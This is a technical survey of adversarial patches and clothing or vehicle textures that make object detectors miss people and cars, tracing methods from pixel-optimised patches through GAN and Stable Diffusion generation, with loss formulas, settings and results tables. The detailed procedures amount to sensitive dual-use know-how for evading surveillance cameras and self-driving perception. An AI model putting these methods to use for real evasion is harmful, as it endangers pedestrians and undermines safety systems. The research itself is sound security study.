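# Adversarial physical textures for object detectors generated with diffusion models

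## How object detectors and diffusion models work

An adversarial physical texture is a printed pattern that makes an object detector miss or misclassify the person or vehicle underneath it. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars depend on such models. A flat picture on a T-shirt or placard is called an adversarial patch, while a pattern that covers most of a garment or car body, so that it works from many angles, is usually called a texture.

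Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, hid people from a detector with a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres that each person held in front of the body. Patterns from that period tended to be conspicuous. Since 2023, researchers have tried to make more ordinary-looking ones with diffusion models, the technology behind most text-to-image generators. Researchers have different reasons for studying these patches. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, present theirs as protection against unwanted monitoring, while Thys and colleagues presented theirs as a warning about security cameras. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, are concerned about cars failing to detect pedestrians.

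### What a detector outputs and what an attack lowers

Many of the attacks target YOLO detectors. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and uses a single network to predict two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has five numbers: two for its centre, one each for width and height, and a confidence that it contains an object, which later work calls objectness. In the original version, this confidence also reflects how well the box fits the object. The network also outputs class probabilities, which give the chance that an object, if present, is a person, a car or a dog, for example. YOLOv2, the version that Thys and colleagues attacked, has five boxes per cell and a separate list of class scores for each box.

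A box's detection score is its objectness multiplied by the probability of its class. The software discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box too much, so that each object ends up with one box.

Suppose a box around a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.90 and a probability of 0.95 for the class "person". Its score is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and at a threshold of 0.5 the system reports a person. A printed pattern on the pedestrian's shirt then lowers the objectness to 0.40 without changing the class probability. The score falls to 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the system discards the box and does not report the pedestrian, even though the box's coordinates may still be exactly right.

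A threshold is a yes-or-no step, and it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Attacks therefore work on the raw scores that come before it. The basic detection loss, in the form that Lin and colleagues use, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{det} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \left( p_{obj}^{\,j}(I_i') \cdot p_{person}^{\,j}(I_i') \right)$$

Here $I_i'$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training photographs with the pattern pasted onto the people in it, and $j$ runs over all the boxes the detector predicts for that photograph. The loss is the score of the most confident person box in each photograph, averaged over the batch. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of a network, gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pattern. The optimiser repeatedly moves the pattern a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The detector's weights stay fixed throughout.

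Because the loss uses only the highest box score in each image, a photograph of four people contributes just one box to each update. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) attribute slow and unstable training to this, and instead average the scores of all boxes that overlap a labelled person.

The patch's effectiveness also depends on which score the loss contains. Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the loss on YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.4. The detector found 26.46% of the people when the patch minimised objectness alone, 39.31% when it minimised the product of objectness and class probability, and 77.58% when it minimised class probability alone, compared with 87.14% for a patch of random noise. Minimising the class score tended to make the detector assign people to another class. One patch optimised on the product looked like a teddy bear, and the detector also classified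 it as one.

That comparison does not apply directly to newer detectors, many of which have no objectness score to minimise. YOLOv8 dropped it and kept only the branches for classes and box coordinates, according to MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv8*. DETR, the transformer-based detector introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), outputs a fixed number of predictions and uses an extra class, "no object", for those that match nothing. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) also reports that, among the 2026 models, YOLO26 and the larger variants of YOLO27 do not use non-maximum suppression. For a detector without an objectness output, the loss is only the class probability of "person", so the first factor in the worked example above drops out.

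### Average precision and attack success rate

To score a detector one first has to decide when a predicted box counts as correct. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Attack papers usually accept a box if its class is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. An accepted box is a true positive (TP), any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and a true object without an accepted box is a false negative (FN). From these counts follow

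$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall into one number, which an attacker tries to lower. KAUST Academy's course notes, *Understanding mAP*, compute it by sorting all predicted boxes by confidence, calculating precision and recall at each rank, and taking the area under the resulting curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, so the two are equal when "person" is the only class tested. Both depend on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. Intel's user guide *FPGA AI Suite* (2024) contrasts mAP at a single overlap threshold of 0.5 with the COCO benchmark's stricter average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

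Attack success rate (ASR) is simpler. Cao and colleagues define it as

$$ASR = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP'}$$

where $TP'$ is the number of true objects. It is the share of objects for which the detector produces no valid box.

An invented test set of three pedestrians shows how AP and ASR differ. Before the attack, the pedestrians' boxes score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.855, and the detector also draws a false box around a lamp post with a score of 0.60. All three people rank above the lamp post, so AP is 1. The third pedestrian then puts on the printed pattern, and their score drops to 0.38. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses one person in three, so the ASR is 33%. At a threshold of 0.3, it misses nobody, so the ASR is zero. AP is the same in both cases because the ranked list still includes the box at 0.38. That box now ranks below the lamp post, where precision is 3/4, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3,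 or about 0.92. This assumes that the evaluation code keeps low-scoring boxes. If it first discards everything under 0.5, AP also depends on that threshold. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and two ASRs at different thresholds are not comparable.

Thys et al. and Lin et al. use the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the ground truth instead of human labels, so the clean score is 100% by construction. Their figures therefore measure how much the pattern changes the detector's output. Cao et al. point out that both measures can also overstate an attack, because a person whom the detector marks with several ill-fitting boxes counts as missed.

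### Unknown detectors, printers and curved surfaces

The procedure described so far is a white-box attack because it needs the target model's gradients, and therefore a copy of the model. In a black-box test, the researchers run the finished pattern on a detector whose gradients they did not use. Cao and colleagues distinguish two ways to attack a black-box model. An attacker can query it repeatedly, which takes a lot of resources and is likely to be noticed, or can optimise the pattern against a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on detectors it was not made for.

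Adversarial patches usually transfer only partly to detectors they were not optimised against. One patch by Wang and colleagues, optimised against YOLOv3, had an attack success rate of 70.4% on that detector, but 28.1% on YOLOv4 and 29.3% on Faster R-CNN, an older detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The source image already scored 18.5% on YOLOv4 and 23.3% on Faster R-CNN, so optimisation added 9.6 and 6.0 points.

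A pattern that works as a file can fail as a print, because the camera sees it tilted, small, dim or blurred. The common remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Lin and colleagues credit to Athalye and colleagues. The attacker no longer minimises the loss for one fixed view but its average over random views:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\mathcal{L}_{det}\big(R(I, A_\phi(P))\big)\right]$$

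$P$ is the pattern, $A_\phi$ is a random change to it, and $R$ is the operation that pastes the result into the photograph $I$. In practice, the optimiser draws a new $\phi$ for each photograph, which approximates the average over many steps. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees in either direction, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. They stress that all these operations must be differentiable. The result also depends on the distribution of the changes. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending detectors in self-driving cars, contrasts a road-sign attack that draws sign sizes uniformly with one that takes them from real driving traces.

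Total variation loss addresses a related difficulty. Left alone, the optimiser tends to produce pixel-level speckle, which a printer or a camera a few metres away will blur. The extra term

$$TV(P) = \sum_{\text{pixels of } P} \sqrt{d_{\rightarrow}^{\,2} + d_{\downarrow}^{\,2}}$$

adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels: for each pixel, $d_{\rightarrow}$ is the difference in value from the pixel to its right and $d_{\downarrow}$ the difference from the pixel below. The sum is small for smooth areas of colour and large for noise. Lin and colleagues add it to the detection loss with a weight of 0.1.

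Pasting a flat picture onto a photograph models a patch on a chest fairly well, but it works poorly for a car seen from all sides. To model whole surfaces, researchers use computer graphics. A 3D model consists of many small triangles, and a UV map lays its surface out flat, like a sewing pattern for a jacket. Each corner of each triangle has two coordinates, u and v, that give its position on a square texture image. Whatever is at that position in the image appears at the corresponding point on the object. The layout has seams, where regions that touch on the object are far apart in the image, so a motif that crosses a seam may not line up.

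A differentiable renderer draws the textured object from a chosen camera position and passes gradients from the drawn image back to the texture. For each image pixel, the renderer finds the visible surface point, looks up its u and v coordinates, and mixes the colours of the nearest texture pixels. If one texture pixel contributes 40% of the mixture, it receives 40% of the gradient that arrives at the image pixel (before any adjustment for lighting). A single texture can collect gradients from hundreds of viewpoints, which extends EOT to changes in camera angle and distance that flat pasting can only approximate.

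### How a diffusion model draws a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training takes a real picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The step number $t$ runs from 0 to a maximum $T$, for instance 1,000. The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ increases, so almost nothing of the picture remains near $T$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the picture has a weight of 0.5 and the noise has a weight of 0.87.

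A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, usually of a design called a U-Net, receives the noisy picture and the step number and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights until the estimate is close to the noise that went in. With the estimate in hand one can solve the mixing formula for the clean picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

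From heavy noise this guess is poor, so a sampler does not stop there. It goes down to a slightly lower noise level and guesses again. The original method adds some fresh noise at each step. Denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM), a later sampling scheme, can leave the fresh noise out and reuse the estimated noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

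The starting noise is then the only source of randomness, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture. The scheme also allows long jumps between noise levels. Wang and colleagues give 50 steps as the default for a full picture, while Lin and colleagues use only three in each round of their optimisation, starting from a half-noised patch.

Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of the attacks, is a latent diffusion model, which means it does all this in a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the picture to a small array of numbers called the latent, the model denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent $z_0$ back into pixels. The encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels becomes a 64 by 64 array with four channels, which has one forty-eighth as many numbers.

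The prompt comes in through text conditioning. A text encoder converts the words into a list of vectors $c$, and the denoising network takes these as a further input, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, usually by way of attention layers that relate regions of the picture to words. On its own this often ties the picture to the prompt too loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the tie. During training the prompt is missing from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise with and without it. At each sampling step the program runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference:

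$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the encoding of an empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the formula gives the prediction with the prompt. Wang and colleagues use the default of 7.5. If the network predicts 0.20 for one entry of the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

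### How the detector's gradient reaches the generator

Every operation in the last few paragraphs is a sum, a product or a neural network, so every one has a derivative. A deterministic sampler is a long function from a starting latent and a prompt encoding to a picture. If that picture serves as the pattern $P$, and the pasting or rendering step is differentiable too, the detection loss at the far end has a gradient with respect to the latent at the start:

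$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I'}\cdot\frac{\partial I'}{\partial P}\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

The gradient passes backward through the detector, the pasting step, the decoder and then the denoising steps in reverse order. The optimiser uses it to change the latent, and the sampler generates a new image from that latent, so the pixels change only indirectly.

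The long tail of this product is expensive, because each denoising step contains a full pass through the U-Net whose intermediate values have to stay in memory. From the DDIM formula, the derivative of one step is

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t} = a_t + b_t\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}$$

where $a_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$ and $b_t$ is another number fixed by the noise schedule. Wang and colleagues, who go through 25 such steps, drop the U-Net term. What remains is a product of plain numbers in which nearly everything cancels, so the gradient at the finished latent travels back to the start multiplied by a constant. That saves a great deal of memory, but the approximation ignores how the denoising network itself responds when the latent changes.

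An attack can also change the prompt through its encoding $c$. Words are discrete, so small gradient steps can't adjust them, but $c$ is a list of real numbers and can be adjusted this way. Because $c$ is used at every denoising step, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the steps. Roughly speaking, changing the latent gives another picture of the same subject, while changing the encoding shifts the subject or the style.

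In either case, the optimiser searches only the pictures that the generator can produce, whereas Thys and colleagues searched all possible arrangements of pixels. We can therefore expect the result to look like an ordinary print, but the pattern with the lowest detection loss may be one that no prompt or latent would produce.

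## Printed attacks before diffusion models, 2018 to 2023

Early printed attacks on object detectors targeted road signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes altered stop signs that a detector misreads or ignores, and harmless-looking stickers that make it report objects that do not exist. Stop signs suit this kind of attack because they all have the same shape and colour. People differ in clothing, skin colour, size and pose, and a body has no fixed spot for a patch, so Thys and colleagues needed a different procedure to attack person detectors in 2019.

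### Patches optimised pixel by pixel

Thys and colleagues worked with photographs of many different people. The detector first marked the people in each photograph. The program then pasted the current patch at a set position relative to each box and adjusted its pixels to lower the loss. Besides the detection score and the total variation loss, they minimised a non-printability score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

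Here $C$ is a set of colours that a printer can reproduce. Each pixel $p$ of the patch adds its distance from the nearest printable colour, so the sum is zero if the printer can reproduce the whole patch.

None of these terms measures how the patch looks to people. Starting from random pixels, the optimiser produced garish patterns that look more like noise than a picture. The patch caused YOLOv2 to miss about three people in four. Its failures occurred when it was away from the centre of the body, the only place the optimiser had put it. Thys and colleagues also reported that their patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

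### Searching a GAN for natural-looking patches

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, showed a set of patches to 24 people and asked which ones looked natural. Only two people (8.3%) chose the patch by Thys and colleagues. To make patches that would pass as ordinary prints, Hu's group used a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs.

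One attack made its patches with pretrained generators, mainly BigGAN, which generates images of a chosen class at 128 by 128 pixels. The class was set to "dog", and the attack optimized only the latent vector, a list of 120 numbers, while the generator's weights stayed fixed. At each step, the program generated a dog, pasted it onto the people in the training photographs, and backpropagated the detection loss through the detector and the generator to update the latent vector. Attacks that use diffusion models work the same way, except that a GAN generates its image in a single pass.

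The optimiser can still push latent values far from zero, where the generator tends to produce distorted pictures because it was trained only on latent vectors from a standard normal distribution. Hu's group therefore clipped each value to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ keeps the picture more realistic but restricts the optimiser's search. Their default of 50 is loose, since fewer than one in ten thousand standard normal values lies further than 4 from zero.

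The dog patches by Hu's group looked better than the earlier patch by Thys and colleagues but were less effective. On YOLOv2, a dog patch optimised against that detector lowered mAP to 12.06%, compared with 2.13% for the Thys patch and 69.63% for a plain white square. The Thys patch was stronger than every dog patch on all six detectors tested, including Faster R-CNN, even though Hu's group had optimised one dog patch directly against that detector. When a dog patch was printed on a T-shirt and worn about two metres from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny still detected the wearer in 23.80% of cases in a laboratory and 44.33% on a balcony.

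Hu and colleagues think that natural-looking patches unavoidably lose some strength. They argue that an attack needs a distortion that has an outsized effect on the detector's output, and that training on large sets of photographs has already made detectors robust to most natural distortions. To check this, they made five patches with latent vectors of different sizes and had ten people rank them by how natural they looked. The less natural patches were stronger, which agrees with the comparison above, although the sample was small. The subject of the picture also affected the patch's strength. Patches showing a bulbul, a penguin and a peacock were all weaker than the dogs on the detectors they were made for. Anime faces from a second generator, StyleGAN2, left YOLOv4-tiny with an mAP of 34% to 40%, compared with 8.67% for the dog.

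Their results under simulated camera conditions were worse. When they tested a patch with rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering together, mAP rose from 8.67% to 63.37%, so the detector had recovered most of its accuracy. Optimising the patch under the same changes, a method called expectation over transformation, only lowered mAP to 60.44%. They suspect that the GAN's latent space is too small to contain a picture that survives all of them. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) is more hopeful and says that object-like patterns survive printing and filming better than random-looking ones. The GAN figures don't support that, though the test had no noise-like patch for comparison.

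*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) summarises work by Doan and colleagues, who used a GAN trained on flowers to make flower-like patches against an image classifier. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) does not use the detector's gradient. Its program repeatedly adds random noise to the latent vector, generates a patch from each version, and tests each patch against the detector. An evolution strategy uses the results to estimate which way to move the latent vector, so the attacker needs the detector's outputs but not its weights.

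Lin and colleagues, who introduced the first diffusion-based patches in 2023, named three faults in this approach: GANs tend to produce only a few kinds of picture (mode collapse), a satisfactory patch takes a lot of manual tuning, and image quality remains modest. The 2021 results partly support the last two criticisms. Optimising with blur or partial covering often became unstable and gave unrealistic patches, and in a second survey 62.5% of participants judged one of the GAN's dogs natural, compared with 100% for a photograph of a real dog. Hu's group expected better generators to close that gap. Like the cardboard square of 2019, their patches worked only while they faced the camera.

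### Cloth that works when the wearer turns

A different group, led by Zhanhao Hu at Tsinghua University, addressed the problem of viewing angle. When a person with a patch on the chest turns, the camera sees only a strip of it. Covering the garment with copies of the patch does not fully solve this, because the camera then tends to see pieces of several copies and no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Their solution, AdvTexture, is a pattern in which any large enough piece works as a patch.

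They make the texture in two stages. First they train a small generator from scratch, using only convolutions. Its latent is a grid, and a 9 by 9 grid gives a texture of 324 by 324 pixels. Because convolutions apply the same filter at every position, a larger grid gives a larger piece of cloth with the same kind of pattern. Training lowers the detector's scores on random pieces, and a second term in the loss rewards the generator for producing different patterns from different latents. In the second stage they keep the generator fixed and optimise a 4 by 4 latent tile. The tile wraps around, so its right edge continues at its left edge and its top at its bottom. The optimiser crops windows from the repeated tile at random positions, including across the joins, so that the attack doesn't weaken where repeats meet in the finished cloth.

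On YOLOv2, random pieces of this texture lowered AP to 36.2%, while random pieces of a tiled version of the patch by Thys and colleagues left it at 82.7%. The same patch, whole and in its proper place, lowered AP to 35.2%. In the GAN comparison, it lowered AP much further, to 2.13%, with the same detector and test photographs. The two papers' scores for the patch are not interchangeable, probably because the Tsinghua group randomly altered the patches during the test, while the GAN group tested them unaltered and facing straight ahead.

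For the physical test, three people wore clothes made from the printed cloth and turned slowly two metres from a camera. The attack success rate on YOLOv2, averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, was 74.3%, compared with 8.7% for cloth with random colours. It was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the side, where less cloth is visible. The rate was 89.3% for a dress and 28.7% for a skirt, presumably because a skirt shows less cloth. The texture was as conspicuous as the patches of 2019. The generator was not trained to imitate photographs, and nothing else in the method favoured an ordinary look.

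### Imitating camouflage cloth

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to combine the wide viewing angle with a natural appearance. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses a camouflage pattern of small coloured squares, a print that people already wear and that is irregular by design. Its method, AdvCaT, optimises a formula that can produce little besides camouflage, instead of optimising pixels freely.

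The formula builds on the Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into regions around control points so that every location belongs to its nearest point. Each colour has several control points, and moving them changes the shapes of the patches of colour. A hard rule of "nearest point wins" has no useful gradient, so AdvCaT gives each pixel $x$ a probability for each colour $k$:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{w_k(x)}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x) = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

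Here $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how soft the borders are. If a pixel is at distance 1 from the only green point and 3 from the only brown one, then with $\alpha = 1$ green has a weight of 0.37 and brown 0.05, so the pixel is green with a probability of 88%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the probability rises to 98%.

Each pixel must have a single colour, since a weighted blend would give muddy tones that camouflage doesn't have. AdvCaT draws the colour at random according to these probabilities, using Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation of the draw that lets gradients through. The optimiser may also adjust part of the randomness. Giving it more control over the randomness raised the success rate but made the result look less like camouflage, the same trade-off as in the GAN work.

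To make the pattern work from all viewing angles, they dressed 3D models of people in it and used a differentiable renderer. Cloth creases and stretches, which is hard to imitate on a UV map because the map has seams. Distorting the map can move colours from the back of a T-shirt, or from the empty background, onto the front. They made a second map on which neighbouring points on the garment stay neighbours, and computed the distortion there. The original map still supplied the colours and the shapes for printing. They also randomly deformed the 3D model. On Faster R-CNN, real clothes with the pattern had an attack success rate of 85.94%, compared with 19.27% for clothes optimised without the two deformations and 0% for ordinary random camouflage.

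These figures also come from a stricter test than the one for AdvTexture. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, a person inside an oversized box counts as missed, so Hu, Chu and colleagues recalculated the success rates on Faster R-CNN in simulation with a threshold of 0.1. AdvTexture fell from 99.98% to 21.73%, while AdvCaT fell only from 99.52% to 99.21%. Much of AdvTexture's apparent success on that detector therefore came from badly fitting boxes. Its physical tests also used the 0.5 threshold, so its 93.0% success rate on Faster R-CNN with real clothes probably overstates the effect.

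In a survey of 93 people, the camouflage T-shirt scored 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness, close to one of two shirts with ordinary prints (5.05) but below the other (6.08). The participants saw pictures of a computer model, not the clothes themselves. The pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN still transferred unevenly, succeeding in 92.22% of cases on the closely related Mask R-CNN but in only 23.26% on YOLOv3. AdvCaT can vary the colours of its camouflage, but a floral or cartoon print would need a new formula. Researchers have continued to refine camouflage without diffusion models. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assemble it from learnable tiles and report an average attack success rate of 86.2% over several detectors.

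### Vehicles, from black-box search to the whole surface

A car is rigid, so its surface doesn't crease, but the early attacks on vehicle detectors relied on driving simulators that pass no gradients back to the texture. In *CAMOU*, Zhang et al. (2019) therefore trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together and predict the detection score for a given camouflage. They alternated between improving this imitation and searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) replaces the imitation with a discrete search that does not need the detector's weights or a differentiable renderer. Both methods repeat a small mosaic over the car. The dual attention suppression attack (DAS, 2021) used a differentiable renderer and aimed to draw the model's attention away from the car, but it painted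 only the roof, bonnet and doors.

In *FCA*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) extended the texture to the whole car except the glass, tyres and lights. They optimised it on YOLOv3 and tested it on other detectors with images from CARLA, a driving simulator. YOLOv5 correctly detected the unpainted car in 92.07% of the images, the CAMOU car in 74.01%, the DAS car in 72.58% and the FCA car in 32.07%. Extending DAS to the whole car lowered its rate to 60.52%, so coverage alone explains about 12 of the 40 percentage points between DAS and FCA.

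According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), the next method, the differentiable transformation attack (DTA), kept the repeated mosaic but used a network that learns how rendering changes an object's appearance and that lets gradients through. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, 2023) replaced the usual texture layout with triplanar mapping, which projects the pattern onto the car from three perpendicular directions and so depends less on the shape of one particular model. ACTIVE also lowers the detection scores of all classes, not only "car", so that the detector does not report a truck instead.

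Wang, Jiang and colleagues considered their camouflage natural to human eyes, but only the smoothness term in their loss served this aim. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *CNCA*. They found that the most successful vehicle textures, all optimised at pixel level, were easy for people to spot, so they used a pretrained diffusion model.

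## The first patches sampled from Stable Diffusion, 2023

In July 2023, Lin and colleagues published what they believe to be the first adversarial patches for object detectors made with a diffusion model. They had the same aim as Hu's group, which used a GAN to generate patches that looked like dogs in 2021, and one researcher, Jun-Cheng Chen, worked on both projects. Lin's group replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed the optimisation loop so that the diffusion model partly redraws the patch at every iteration.

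### One iteration of the attack

The attack starts from a prompt, for example "A high quality photo of a Pomeranian, clean background", and a negative prompt, which lists what the picture should not contain, such as deformed bodies. Stable Diffusion generates the initial patch from pure noise. Lin and colleagues prefer a generated picture to a photograph because it fits the prompt better, and because Stable Diffusion may not represent an arbitrary photograph well.

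The program keeps the current patch $P$ as a latent. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The program adds random noise to $P$ up to step 500 of 1,000. Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the picture then has a weight of about 0.53 in the mixture and the noise about 0.85.
2. The denoising network removes the noise in three DDIM steps, at noise levels 500, 334 and 168, using the same prompt as before. This gives a redrawn patch $P'$ with the same subject as $P$ but slightly different details.
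3. The program decodes $P'$, varies its brightness and contrast, adds a little pixel noise, and pastes it onto the people in a batch of training photographs. The target detector has already located these people in the clean photographs.
4. The detector processes the patched photographs. The program takes the highest person score in each one, averages these scores, and adds the total variation of $P'$.
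5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this sum back through the whole chain to $P$. Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, then changes $P$ slightly.

In one formula, the attack solves

$$\min_P \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{det}\big(R(I_i, A_\phi(P'))\big) + 0.1\; TV(P'), \qquad P' = \text{redraw}(P, \text{prompt}, \text{new noise})$$

The optimiser changes $P$, but the loss depends only on the redrawn patch $P'$. The GAN attack had no redrawing step. Lin and colleagues used batches of eight photographs for most detectors, four for YOLOv3 and one for YOLOv4, because the larger detectors need more memory.

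### Why the noise helps, and how much to add

The detector's gradient leads the optimiser to make changes that lower the score, whether or not the result still looks like a dog. Over hundreds of these changes to a latent, small distortions add up. Adding noise hides the finest distortions, and the denoising network fills in new detail that fits the prompt, so a change lowers the loss only if its effect remains after denoising.

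The noise also changes each time, so the optimiser works with many slightly different versions of the same picture. Lin and colleagues believe this gives the optimiser more directions to explore. The effect resembles that of expectation over transformation, which randomly varies the angle or lighting instead of redrawing the picture.

Partly noising a picture and then denoising it was already an established way to edit images. *SDEdit* (2021) uses this method to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures, and reports that adding more noise makes the result look more realistic but follow the strokes less closely. With too much noise, the result is a random realistic picture unrelated to the strokes.

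The adversarial patch has the same trade-off, and the noise level also affects the gradient. Below about 30% of the maximum noise level, the results resembled those of the GAN attack. At step 300 the picture still has a weight of about 0.77, so the network redraws little and most distortions remain.

Above about 70% (step 700 of 1,000), training slowed down because the gradient nearly vanished. At step 700, the weight of $P$ in the mixture is only about 0.29, so the redrawn patch $P'$ depends mostly on the new noise and the prompt, and changing $P$ hardly changes it. At step 1,000, almost nothing of $P$ is left, so almost none of the detector's gradient reaches it. The redrawn patches looked good, but the detection loss had little effect on them, and they drifted away from the original subject.

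Lin and colleagues recommend a noise level between 40% and 60%, but the evidence for this range is fairly thin. They compared each optimised patch with its initial version using CLIP, a model that measures how similar two images are in content, and averaged the results for four patches at each noise level. The four differed in the size of the denoising steps, which had little visible effect. CLIP similarity shows how much of the original subject survives, but it does not measure the strength of the attack, and they give no mAP for the different noise levels. They also found that the patch lost its natural look without the prompt during the updates.

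The choice of three denoising steps was partly due to limited GPU memory. In a supplement to the later conference version, Lin and colleagues estimate that ordinary backpropagation needs 4.1 GB for each denoising step plus 6.2 GB for everything else. Three steps therefore take 18.5 GB, which fits on their 24 GB graphics card, but five would take 26.7 GB.

The supplement avoids this limit with the adjoint method, which treats deterministic denoising as a differential equation, $dx/dt = f(x,t)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, $a = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x$, then follows an equation of its own:

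$$\frac{da}{dt} = -a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The program solves this equation along the same path in reverse. It does not have to store every intermediate result, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. The diffusion part needs 2.9 GB and the detector part 5.0 GB for a batch of 16 photographs.

Backpropagating through the denoising steps is still slow, so the program does it only once per update. It sums the detector's gradients with respect to the finished patch over all 614 training photographs, then backpropagates the sum through the diffusion model. This raised the speed from about 1 to 31 photographs per second.

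### Attack strength and transfer

Lin and colleagues optimised a separate patch against each of nine detectors and a tenth against all nine together. They tested the patches on 288 photographs from the INRIA Person dataset. The table shows some of the results. Every detector's mAP on the clean photographs is 100 by construction, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | Optimised on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN | Average over nine |
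|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | YOLOv2 | 11.62 | 60.25 | 29.94 | 52.02 | 41.18 |
| Diffusion | YOLOv4 | 53.50 | 14.47 | 60.97 | 60.40 | 55.28 |
| Diffusion | YOLOv4-tiny | 22.80 | 68.89 | 8.45 | 51.26 | 38.35 |
| Diffusion | Faster R-CNN | 30.14 | 61.99 | 42.43 | 37.81 | 43.78 |
| Diffusion | All nine | 15.46 | 44.45 | 17.41 | 49.31 | 32.35 |
| GAN (Hu's group) | YOLOv4-tiny | 34.76 | 46.80 | 8.67 | 59.97 | 36.99 |
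| Noise-like (Thys and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | 2.68 | 12.89 | 3.25 | 39.41 | 19.86 |

The patches optimised on a single detector transfer poorly to others. Across the nine patches, the average mAP is 21 on the patch's own detector and 46 on the other eight. Transfer can be poor even between detectors from the same family. The patch optimised on YOLOv4-tiny left the full YOLOv4 with an mAP of 68.89, which is worse for the attacker than the 63.55 for an unoptimised generated picture.

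The Faster R-CNN patch was slightly stronger on Deformable DETR (35.18), a transformer-based detector, than on Faster R-CNN itself, so a difference in architecture does not reliably prevent transfer either.

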